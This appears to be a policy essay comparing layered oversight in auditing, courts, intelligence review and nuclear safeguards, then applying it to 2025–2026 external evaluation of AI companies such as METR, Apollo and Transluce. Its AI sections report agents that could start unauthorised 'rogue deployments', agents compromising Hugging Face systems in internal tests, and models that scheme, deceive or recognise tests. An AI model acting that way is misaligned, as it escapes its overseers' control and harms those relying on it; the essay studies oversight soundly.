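GAO's *Peer Review* lists six rounds of reviews, covering years from 2004 to 2022, and every result was favourable. This could mean that GAO was consistently good or that reviews of this kind rarely fail anybody, and the results alone don't show which. Auditing standards require a review at least once every three years, according to GAO's *2013 Peer Review Results Final Report*, yet GAO lists none between those for 2016 and 2022.

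Foreign reviewers have the large advantage that no American politician can dismiss them, but they are a small group. Norway and Canada had helped review GAO before (GAO, 2014), and so had New Zealand (GAO, 2017). Inviting another country's auditors will not reveal a blind spot if the whole profession shares it.

### Enron and the private auditors

Private audit firms had a similar system in 2001, in which they reviewed each other every three years (CNN, 2002). Deloitte & Touche was reviewing Arthur Andersen when Andersen's client Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt that December after what appeared to be years of accounting fraud. Deloitte examined 240 of Andersen's audits, added extra checks because of Enron, and concluded that Andersen's quality controls gave "reasonable assurance" of meeting professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit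 Standards Pass Review*. Andersen's previous review, in 1998, had reported no problems either.

Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's record-keeping and its communication with clients' audit committees. But Deloitte was judging Andersen's system as a whole, and a firm with reasonable procedures can still fail disastrously with one important client. A review that averages across 240 audits is poor protection against such a failure.

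Andersen also had strong reasons to keep Enron happy. Enron paid Andersen roughly $50 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting, according to FindLaw's *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence*. The law makes managers buy an audit, but consulting is optional, so a difficult auditor could lose the consulting work, which was the more profitable half of the business.

Andersen was only one of Enron's overseers. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff investigation, describes the failure of at least six others:

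- Enron's directors asked few probing questions and approved deals that made much of the fraud possible.
- Investment banks designed and sold financial products that appear to have helped hide Enron's true position.
- Lawyers gave opinions that were critical to some of the same deals.
- All 15 analysts who covered Enron at major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares when news of its misdeeds broke. Three weeks later, ten still were.
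- Credit rating agencies rated its debt as a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reviewed none of the annual reports that Enron filed after 1997.

The overseers were far from independent of one another, so they provided less redundancy than their number suggested. Many relied on accounts that Andersen had certified. The SEC left all auditing to private firms. Several of the analysts' employers wanted Enron's banking business, which gave the analysts much the same reason to be lenient as Andersen had. Two regulators also each left a check to the other. Enron applied for an exemption from a law on utility companies, and it benefited merely from having applied in good faith. The SEC and the federal energy regulator each said that the other should have checked its good faith, according to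 the committee's *Report Reveals "Systemic and Catastrophic Failure" of Financial Oversight in Enron Case* (2002).

In 1933 several senators suggested that government auditors inspect companies' accounts, but the accounting profession argued that the market was too large and complex for them. From 1977 a five-member Public Oversight Board supervised accounting firms' peer reviews. The profession largely paid for the board, which had no legal authority. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* describes how the board's members resigned in January 2002, after the SEC's chairman proposed a replacement for the board without consulting them.

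Congress created a stronger body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in July 2002, weeks after the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a larger accounting fraud. The PCAOB can set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and fine or suspend them. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and other firms at least every three years. It must publish a report on each inspection, although parts can stay confidential.

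### Are the audits better, or the inspectors more lenient?

The PCAOB calls an audit deficient when the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all the firms it inspected, the deficiency rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*. The rate for the four largest firms was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in the 2025 inspections.

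These rates probably overstate how many ordinary audits are deficient, because the PCAOB selects most of the audits it reviews based on risk. A deficient audit also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which presents the industry's view. This is somewhat reassuring, but the count excludes errors that nobody has found.

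The fall to 8% is harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the overseer may have become more lenient. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. At one firm, Ernst & Young, the share of audits found deficient fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The four firms' reports all had the same date the year before, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks, which might happen if some firms had persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. The post presents this as speculation. Enforcement did weaken. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

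There is also evidence against general leniency. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that in the same year the inspectors found deficiencies in about a third of audits by the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined. The inspectors were still finding problems, but they or their superiors could have gone easier on the largest firms. The Big Four had also been improving before the SEC replaced the board.

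Outsiders cannot tell whether the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has become too lenient, because the law keeps draft reports and most of the firms' objections confidential. A second body could largely settle this by re-inspecting a random sample of the 2025 audits without seeing the PCAOB's findings. If it found that 20% were deficient, that would mean the PCAOB had probably become too lenient.

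The existing process for correcting PCAOB inspections can remove false alarms, but it doesn't catch bad audits that inspectors overlooked, because firms will never complain about those. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report and can then ask the SEC to review the final one. The PCAOB (2026) changed at least one report after such a review. If successful complaints also make inspectors more cautious, the process could cause them to miss more bad audits.

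*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared the roles of public and private bodies in nine audit systems in high-risk American industries. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge the auditors. The study did not measure which systems work best, so it is better evidence of what governments prefer than of what they should do.

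### Appeals

Courts review cases in sequence. A trial court decides a case, the loser may appeal, and a higher court decides whether the trial court made a serious mistake. The higher court usually works from the trial record without hearing new witnesses, and defers to the trial judge on facts. It is better at correcting mistakes of law than at finding evidence that nobody presented.

Suppose a trial court gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If half of the people it wronged appeal, and the higher court corrects 60% of those errors, 70 errors remain. Adding another level of appeal would not help the 50 people who never appealed. Random back-checks would reach some of those cases, but courts do not usually reopen a case that neither side is contesting.

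Appeals are also slow. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding documents about Enron. The firm, which had employed 85,000 people the year before, gave up its licences to audit public companies and soon collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing of the firm was left. An AI developer that lost a year to a mistaken court order might likewise gain little from winning its appeal.

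Delay can also help auditors who broke the rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 keeps the disciplinary cases of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) confidential until appeals to the SEC are over. According to the SEC Historical Society, this encourages firms to litigate and can hide the charges from investors for years.

A court also cannot act until somebody brings a case, and federal courts require that person to show a concrete injury. Secrecy can make this impossible, because the people with the best reason to sue may not know what has happened to them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was probably intercepting their communications. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue because they had not shown that interception was certainly impending.

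### The surveillance court

In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to decide whether the government could secretly monitor suspected spies and international terrorists inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from other federal courts. They normally hear only from the government, because telling suspects about a request to monitor them would defeat its purpose.

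The court approved more than 33,000 applications up to the end of 2012 and refused 11. These figures, which critics often cite as proof that the court approves whatever it receives, leave out applications that government lawyers withdrew or rewrote. The court's presiding judge reported that during three months of 2013, about a quarter of its cases changed substantially after the judges asked questions. This questioning could help only when an application gave the judges some reason to ask.

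This became a serious problem in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI obtained four consecutive orders to monitor Page, each from a different judge. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. For instance, the FBI had not told the court that Page had a past relationship with another US agency and had given it information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about that relationship. The Justice Department conceded that it had lacked sufficient grounds for at least the last two orders.

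All four judges who considered the case relied on the FBI's account of the evidence. Inspector General Horowitz's staff found what the judges had missed because they checked the original evidence. They examined over a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people, which took about 20 months. The court could not have done this for an urgent application. The court's speed and the inspector general's access complemented each other, although the correction came two years after the surveillance had ended.

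Horowitz then checked whether the problem was more widespread. FBI rules require a file of documents supporting each factual claim in an application. His office selected 29 applications from eight FBI field offices and asked for these files. Four files were missing, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported claims, about 20 each on average.

The problem may have been less serious than it sounds, because a missing document does not prove that a claim was false, and many of the errors were small, such as a wrong date. The Justice Department and the FBI examined the 29 applications and judged only a handful of the errors important, and none serious enough to invalidate an order. But they were assessing their own work, and no lawyer for the people under surveillance took part.

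Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, mainly on new or important legal questions. These lawyers can challenge weak arguments, but they may not know when the FBI has left something out. The government can appeal when a judge refuses an application, but the target of a wrongly approved one usually never learns of it and so cannot appeal. The court's special appeals panel did not hear its first case until 2002.

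### How inspectors general check each other

Horowitz could investigate without waiting for Page to sue because Congress gave inspectors general broad powers in 1978. They can open their own investigations, read their agency's records and demand documents from people outside it. Most cannot force former officials to testify. Some agency heads, including the attorney general, can stop an investigation for reasons such as national security, but must tell Congress if they do. Inspectors general cannot punish anyone or order their agency to change, and the president can dismiss them, as he did with 17 in 2025.

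An independent reviewer must examine each inspector general's office at least every three years, under rules set by a council of inspectors general. According to GAO's *Peer Review Reports*, the inspector general's office at the Government Publishing Office, which produces federal documents, reviewed the audit work of GAO's own inspector general in 2024 and passed it. In this system public bodies monitor one another, and because there are several dozen offices, it is easier to avoid pairs that review each other.

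These reviews have the same weakness as the reviews of GAO. The reviewers check whether an office's procedures meet professional standards and whether its staff follow them, but they do not normally reinvestigate the agency. An office could pass by producing excellent files on trivial subjects, even if it never looked at its agency's most dangerous programme.

The council that organises the reviews depends on the executive branch for its funding, so dozens of offices can review each other and still rely on the same funder. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funding, and the websites of several inspectors general went offline.

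### The IAEA and Euratom at the same plants

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working example of overlapping oversight. Nuclear plant operators record how much uranium and plutonium they hold. Inspectors check these records by counting, weighing and measuring what they can. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved the material.

Two inspectorates check nuclear material in the European Union. Euratom, which is part of the EU's institutions, checks that companies use the material as they have declared. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting it to make them. Their tasks differ, but their work overlaps because their inspectors often need to make the same measurements. Their 1973 agreement required them to avoid "unnecessary duplication". According to the IAEA, the agreement also set upper limits on routine inspections and required both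 bodies to calculate in advance how many days they would spend at each plant.

For nearly two decades, the IAEA and Euratom duplicated much of each other's work. At some plants, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors work, and at others the two formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, estimates that in 1990 the two bodies together took more than 600 samples for laboratory analysis when about half as many would have been enough. They were also developing separate video systems. At one fuel plant, the IAEA alone was using 650 inspector-days (one day's work by one inspector) a year.

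In 1992 they agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". At an ordinary nuclear power reactor, it was to work like this:

1. The two bodies agree on a plan, procedures and equipment.
2. Inspectors verify all the nuclear material once a year. They also make three shorter visits, one a quarter, and any extra ones needed to check shipments of used fuel.
3. A single inspector from either body can make a quarterly visit. Euratom's inspectors can install or remove sealed cameras, and a device on each camera records its location so that the IAEA can confirm where it has been.
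4. Staff from both bodies review the recordings together in Luxembourg.
5. Each body reaches its own conclusion.

The IAEA and Euratom generally followed the rule "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each could rely on the other's work. The IAEA still needed enough evidence of its own to be able to disagree with Euratom. Its director general, Hans Blix, told its governing board that a partnership would be acceptable but handing the IAEA's tasks to Euratom would not.

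The IAEA's work in the EU countries covered by the agreement fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year to about 1,200, although the closure of two large plants accounts for some of the drop. At one German fuel plant, the number fell from 450 to 65. The IAEA used some of the time it saved in the new states of the former Soviet Union. Plant operators no longer had to satisfy two sets of conflicting demands.

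Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, measured success mainly in days saved and did not estimate how many diversions the old and new arrangements would each have missed. Some of the repeated samples were surely wasteful, but repetition also lets one laboratory catch another's mistake. If both bodies rely on the same camera or the same inspector's reading of a seal, one error can mislead both, even if they write their conclusions independently. The quality checks reduce this risk, and repeating a small random share of the measurements might be a good compromise.

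Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, discovered after the 1991 Gulf War, while it had a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA acknowledges that its inspections had concentrated on the material and activities that countries declared, so a second inspectorate visiting the same declared sites would probably have missed the programme too. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access. To find undeclared material and activities, inspectors need other methods, such as satellite images, intelligence from governments and tests for traces of uranium.

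Inspection rules can also become outdated, even in nuclear power, which changes slowly compared with software. According to the European Commission, a 2022 evaluation found that Euratom's 2005 rules had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed. Replacement rules took effect in July 2025, 20 years after the originals.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

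Argentina and Brazil were once nuclear rivals. In 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC has each country's inspectors examine the other's sites to keep the results impartial.

*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes how an ABACC inspection works. Inspectors first go to the agency's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, where staff brief them on the site and any unresolved discrepancies and give them the records from the previous inspection. At the site, they compare the operator's records with its official reports, count and weigh the material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras. They then write a report with their own conclusions, and headquarters staff evaluate the results again. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, ABACC may report it to its governing commission,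 which has two members from each country.

The IAEA inspects the same sites as ABACC under an agreement that Argentina, Brazil and the two agencies signed in 1991. The agencies usually inspect together. They have agreed on around 40 sets of procedures for using the same equipment, and ABACC regularly sends the IAEA its inspection reports. But the IAEA must also make independent measurements to verify ABACC's findings, and each agency must reach its own conclusion. As in Europe, the agreement requires them to avoid unnecessary duplication.

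In 2024 ABACC made 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of facilities, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The work took 543 inspector-days at about 75 sites, or about seven per site. The secretariat that runs the system has twelve officers and eleven support staff. ABACC reported 119 inspections in 2025. It is very small compared with national regulators, but its costs are low partly because the IAEA and the two national authorities do much of the work.

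ABACC has no permanent inspectors. Argentina and Brazil each nominate people who spend most of their time working in their own country's nuclear industry. ABACC regards this as an advantage because they understand what they are inspecting. In most systems it would be an obvious conflict of interest, but ABACC reduces this problem by having Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Inspectors have little reason to protect the other country's plants, and national loyalty gives them some reason not to.

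The two countries could still inspect each other too leniently. Both might prefer less intrusive inspections, and each knows that the other will inspect its plants in turn. The commission, which has two members from each country, could also deadlock over an accusation. The IAEA is the main protection against both problems, since it belongs to neither country and can report to its own board. ABACC's arrangement would be much less convincing without it.

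In 2004 Brazil used panels to hide parts of the uranium centrifuges at its Resende plant from IAEA inspectors, saying that it needed to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed on a way to verify the uranium without full sight of the machines. The presence of one overseer can also become an argument for giving another less access. Brazil and Argentina long declined to sign the Additional Protocol, which would have given the IAEA more access, and their supporters pointed to ABACC as evidence that both countries were already under unusually close inspection.

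Citizens learn little about individual sites. ABACC publishes the number of inspections and its overall conclusion. For 2024, it concluded that it had no evidence of either country breaking its commitments. The two national congresses approved the treaty, but voters would find it hard to judge whether the inspectors were doing a good job.

### What the proposal would add

In most of these institutions, the reviewer starts from evidence someone else collected. Deloitte read Andersen's files, appeals judges read the trial record, and GAO's foreign reviewers read GAO's documents. Horowitz's investigation was an exception and found serious problems, but it responded to one political controversy. The proposal would make such fresh inspections routine and direct them at cases nobody had complained about, so it would look for misses, which appeals are especially likely to leave uncorrected.

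It would also give parliament and the public more than one account of the same case. The IAEA and Euratom can disagree, but they share so much evidence that their agreement is only modestly reassuring, and outsiders see little of how they reached it. Three bodies that kept their evidence separate until each had reported would cost more, but their agreement would be more informative.

Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by carefully measuring how much remains in storage, but this method would not work for overseers of AI because copying a model leaves the original unchanged. Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of looking for a few known materials at sites that are hard to hide, and they have had decades to agree on how to measure those materials.

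The proposal also lacks a substitute for national rivalry. Argentina has a reason to want Brazil's violations found, while three agencies of the same government may all want to avoid embarrassing it. International bodies might have better incentives, but the IAEA's powers depend on treaties that took countries many years to negotiate. An overseer created by one country's parliament could start sooner but would have no right to enter a laboratory abroad.

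Comparing cases can mislead because the best-known ones are failures. Enron, Page and Iraq became famous after the usual checks had missed something. If a careful auditor had stopped a similar fraud early, there would have been no bankruptcy and probably no Senate investigation. Violations that nobody discovered are also missing from the record.

A clean record is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a country secretly diverts nuclear material. An inspectorate that detects 90% of diversions has a 76% chance of reporting none in 30 years, while one that detects only 10% has a 97% chance, so the worse inspectorate is more likely to have a clean record. A good inspectorate might also deter diversions, which would make its record cleaner, but an observer who saw only clean reports could not tell whether the inspectors had prevented violations, missed them or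 had none to find.

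## AI oversight arrangements in 2025 and 2026

AI oversight is too new to have a long record. Most of the existing arrangements began in 2025 or 2026, and several are pilots that last only weeks or months. A pilot shows what a company will let outsiders see and publish, but very little about how often the outsiders miss a violation or whether they will still ask awkward questions after ten years of working closely with the company.

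### From testing products to working inside companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model shortly before its release. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit surveying AI companies, that the American and British government institutes had helped check its models for key risks, as had private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates.

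Several evaluators can test one model without providing any redundancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. If a different team handled each subject, each danger had only one outside examiner, and the other teams' work would not reveal that examiner's mistakes.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive and undermine the people in charge of them, thinks testing finished models is not enough. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a model can do serious harm inside a company long before release, the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's agents compromised some of Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, which supports the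 first reason because a check just before release would have come too late.

Apollo's solution is to use embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. They see more than visiting evaluators do but depend more on the company, which controls their access to its offices and computers.

### One evaluator, four companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

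Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's written reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

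METR also disclosed the compromises it had made. A company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise what they shared, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR was fairly reluctant to contest redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

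Some of these choices were probably necessary to get four competitors to take part. But a legislator would want to know which of the four had the worst controls, and METR avoided making that easy to see. The companies lost the power to approve the report before publication, which they had held under some earlier agreements. METR notified them by sending a draft a week in advance, and made only minor changes.

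METR alone examined all four companies, which made the method consistent but provided no redundancy. A blind spot in its tests could make its conclusions about all four companies wrong.

### METR at Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risks from its own Claude models. This is similar to a back-check, except that METR is rechecking a company instead of another overseer. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

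In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

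Anthropic compares its independent evaluators to resident bank examiners. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator with deep access can read that material and report what it implies. To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic wants them to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

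In November METR published two reports on Anthropic. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version of Anthropic's report differed from a private version that METR had read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Its central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two"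 would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private evidence.

In the second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described the kinds of evidence that were missing as far as it could.

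The report still affected public debate, and some people called for new regulation in response. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR on the points where another expert might disagree. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or the staff of a legislative committee read the full version under a duty of secrecy. Its worry about competitors would apply much less to readers who do not build AI models.

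### Can METR check a company that can remove it?

METR had earlier said that it did not claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful accountability. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a newsletter post from the month before METR's staff moved in, argues that it could do neither. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its government examiners.

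METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models. Gyges points out that these can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that it expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

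In its reviews, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and disagreed with the company about a warning threshold, which is some evidence that it will not approve whatever Anthropic writes. But METR could lose its access after a harsh report, so even honest staff have a reason to give way on small points, as METR admits it sometimes did in the four-company assessment.

A contract could reduce this pressure without giving METR any power over Anthropic's products. For example, Anthropic could commit to two years of access that only an outside arbitrator could end early. METR would then have less reason to think about renewal when it wrote something unwelcome, at least until the second year.

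Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, ways governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Government funding could make METR less dependent on companies, but a government that buys Anthropic's products might not want a harsh report either.

### Do OpenAI's four assessors do the same work?

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are mostly different:

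- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the monitoring systems.
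- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to earn rewards by cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo's work will overlap with METR's on problems that arise in training and with Transluce's on tests for deception, so two assessors might notice the same serious problem. But OpenAI has not asked any two of them to answer the same question separately. If METR searches the largest training run and misses something, no other assessor has the task of repeating the search.

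OpenAI could add some duplication fairly cheaply by giving Apollo and METR the same training run and having each list the failures it found before seeing the other's list. Comparing the lists would give a rough estimate of how many failures both had missed.

### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, provides devices and a temporary workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

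Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings. It's good that somebody other than the executives will read them, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed. A legislature could also ask for the full findings.

OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information from the version that Transluce publishes. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks come from internal use, because the public has no other way to learn about those models.

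Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain such limits is an essential part of the pilot. The explanations should stop readers from mistaking a restricted assessment for a complete one, though they will not supply the missing evidence.

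Apollo has also tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming against their developers, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. This familiarity with OpenAI should help Apollo's staff find problems quickly, but it could also make them slow to doubt methods they have spent years examining.

Critics say the access is much narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without OpenAI's advance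 approval. This rule would give an employee who wanted to report a manager good reason to stay silent.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A company may reasonably want to test its security arrangements before giving outsiders more access. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for checking key safety claims. But Transluce agrees with the critics that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

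Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers often follow a similar practice, because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. But the delay should have a fixed limit, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report by making repairs slowly.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to describe as an overseer. It will publish some findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire could still find important flaws, but it has a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because OpenAI might one day buy it.

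There are also fewer independent overseers than agreements. METR works inside Anthropic and with OpenAI, is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Sharing experts is understandable because they are scarce, but if METR overlooks a kind of danger, two rival companies and two public authorities may overlook it too.

### The White House accord

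On 29 September 2026 President Trump and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, announced a voluntary agreement on AI safety with several technology executives. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. It set no dates, but each company committed to have an internal team monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, adopt technical safety controls, and have an independent board committee review compliance.

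In December the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

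A company can meet the auditor deadline before any auditing is done, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before researchers changed the rules.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on a safety test may simply have learned to do well on that test.

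Auditors could begin with simpler facts, such as whether the internal safety team exists, whether it monitors every important system, and whether and how anyone responded the last time it raised an alarm. They could check these facts without a settled science of AI risk.

Under the accord's four commitments, each company monitors itself and hires an outside auditor, but neither the company nor its auditor examines other companies or their auditors. Trump reasoned that the companies would be at stake if something went wrong. That gives them some reason to care about each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all, but it also gives all six a reason to keep near-disasters quiet.

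OpenAI and Anthropic moved closer to overseeing each other in 2025, when each tested the other's models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned in the tests than one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic argued that such testing works better if organisations exchange ideas, because no single team can think of every useful test.

Rival companies have the skill to find each other's faults and a motive to publicise them. They may also exaggerate the faults or agree to go easy on each other. A public body could check for this if it received both companies' raw results, but neither company was required to submit them.

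The task force is a public body, but it has little independence from the president. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, whom the president can dismiss. This gives voters some indirect control through presidential elections, but to use it they would need to know what the task force had done. The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, and it does not cover companies that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon.

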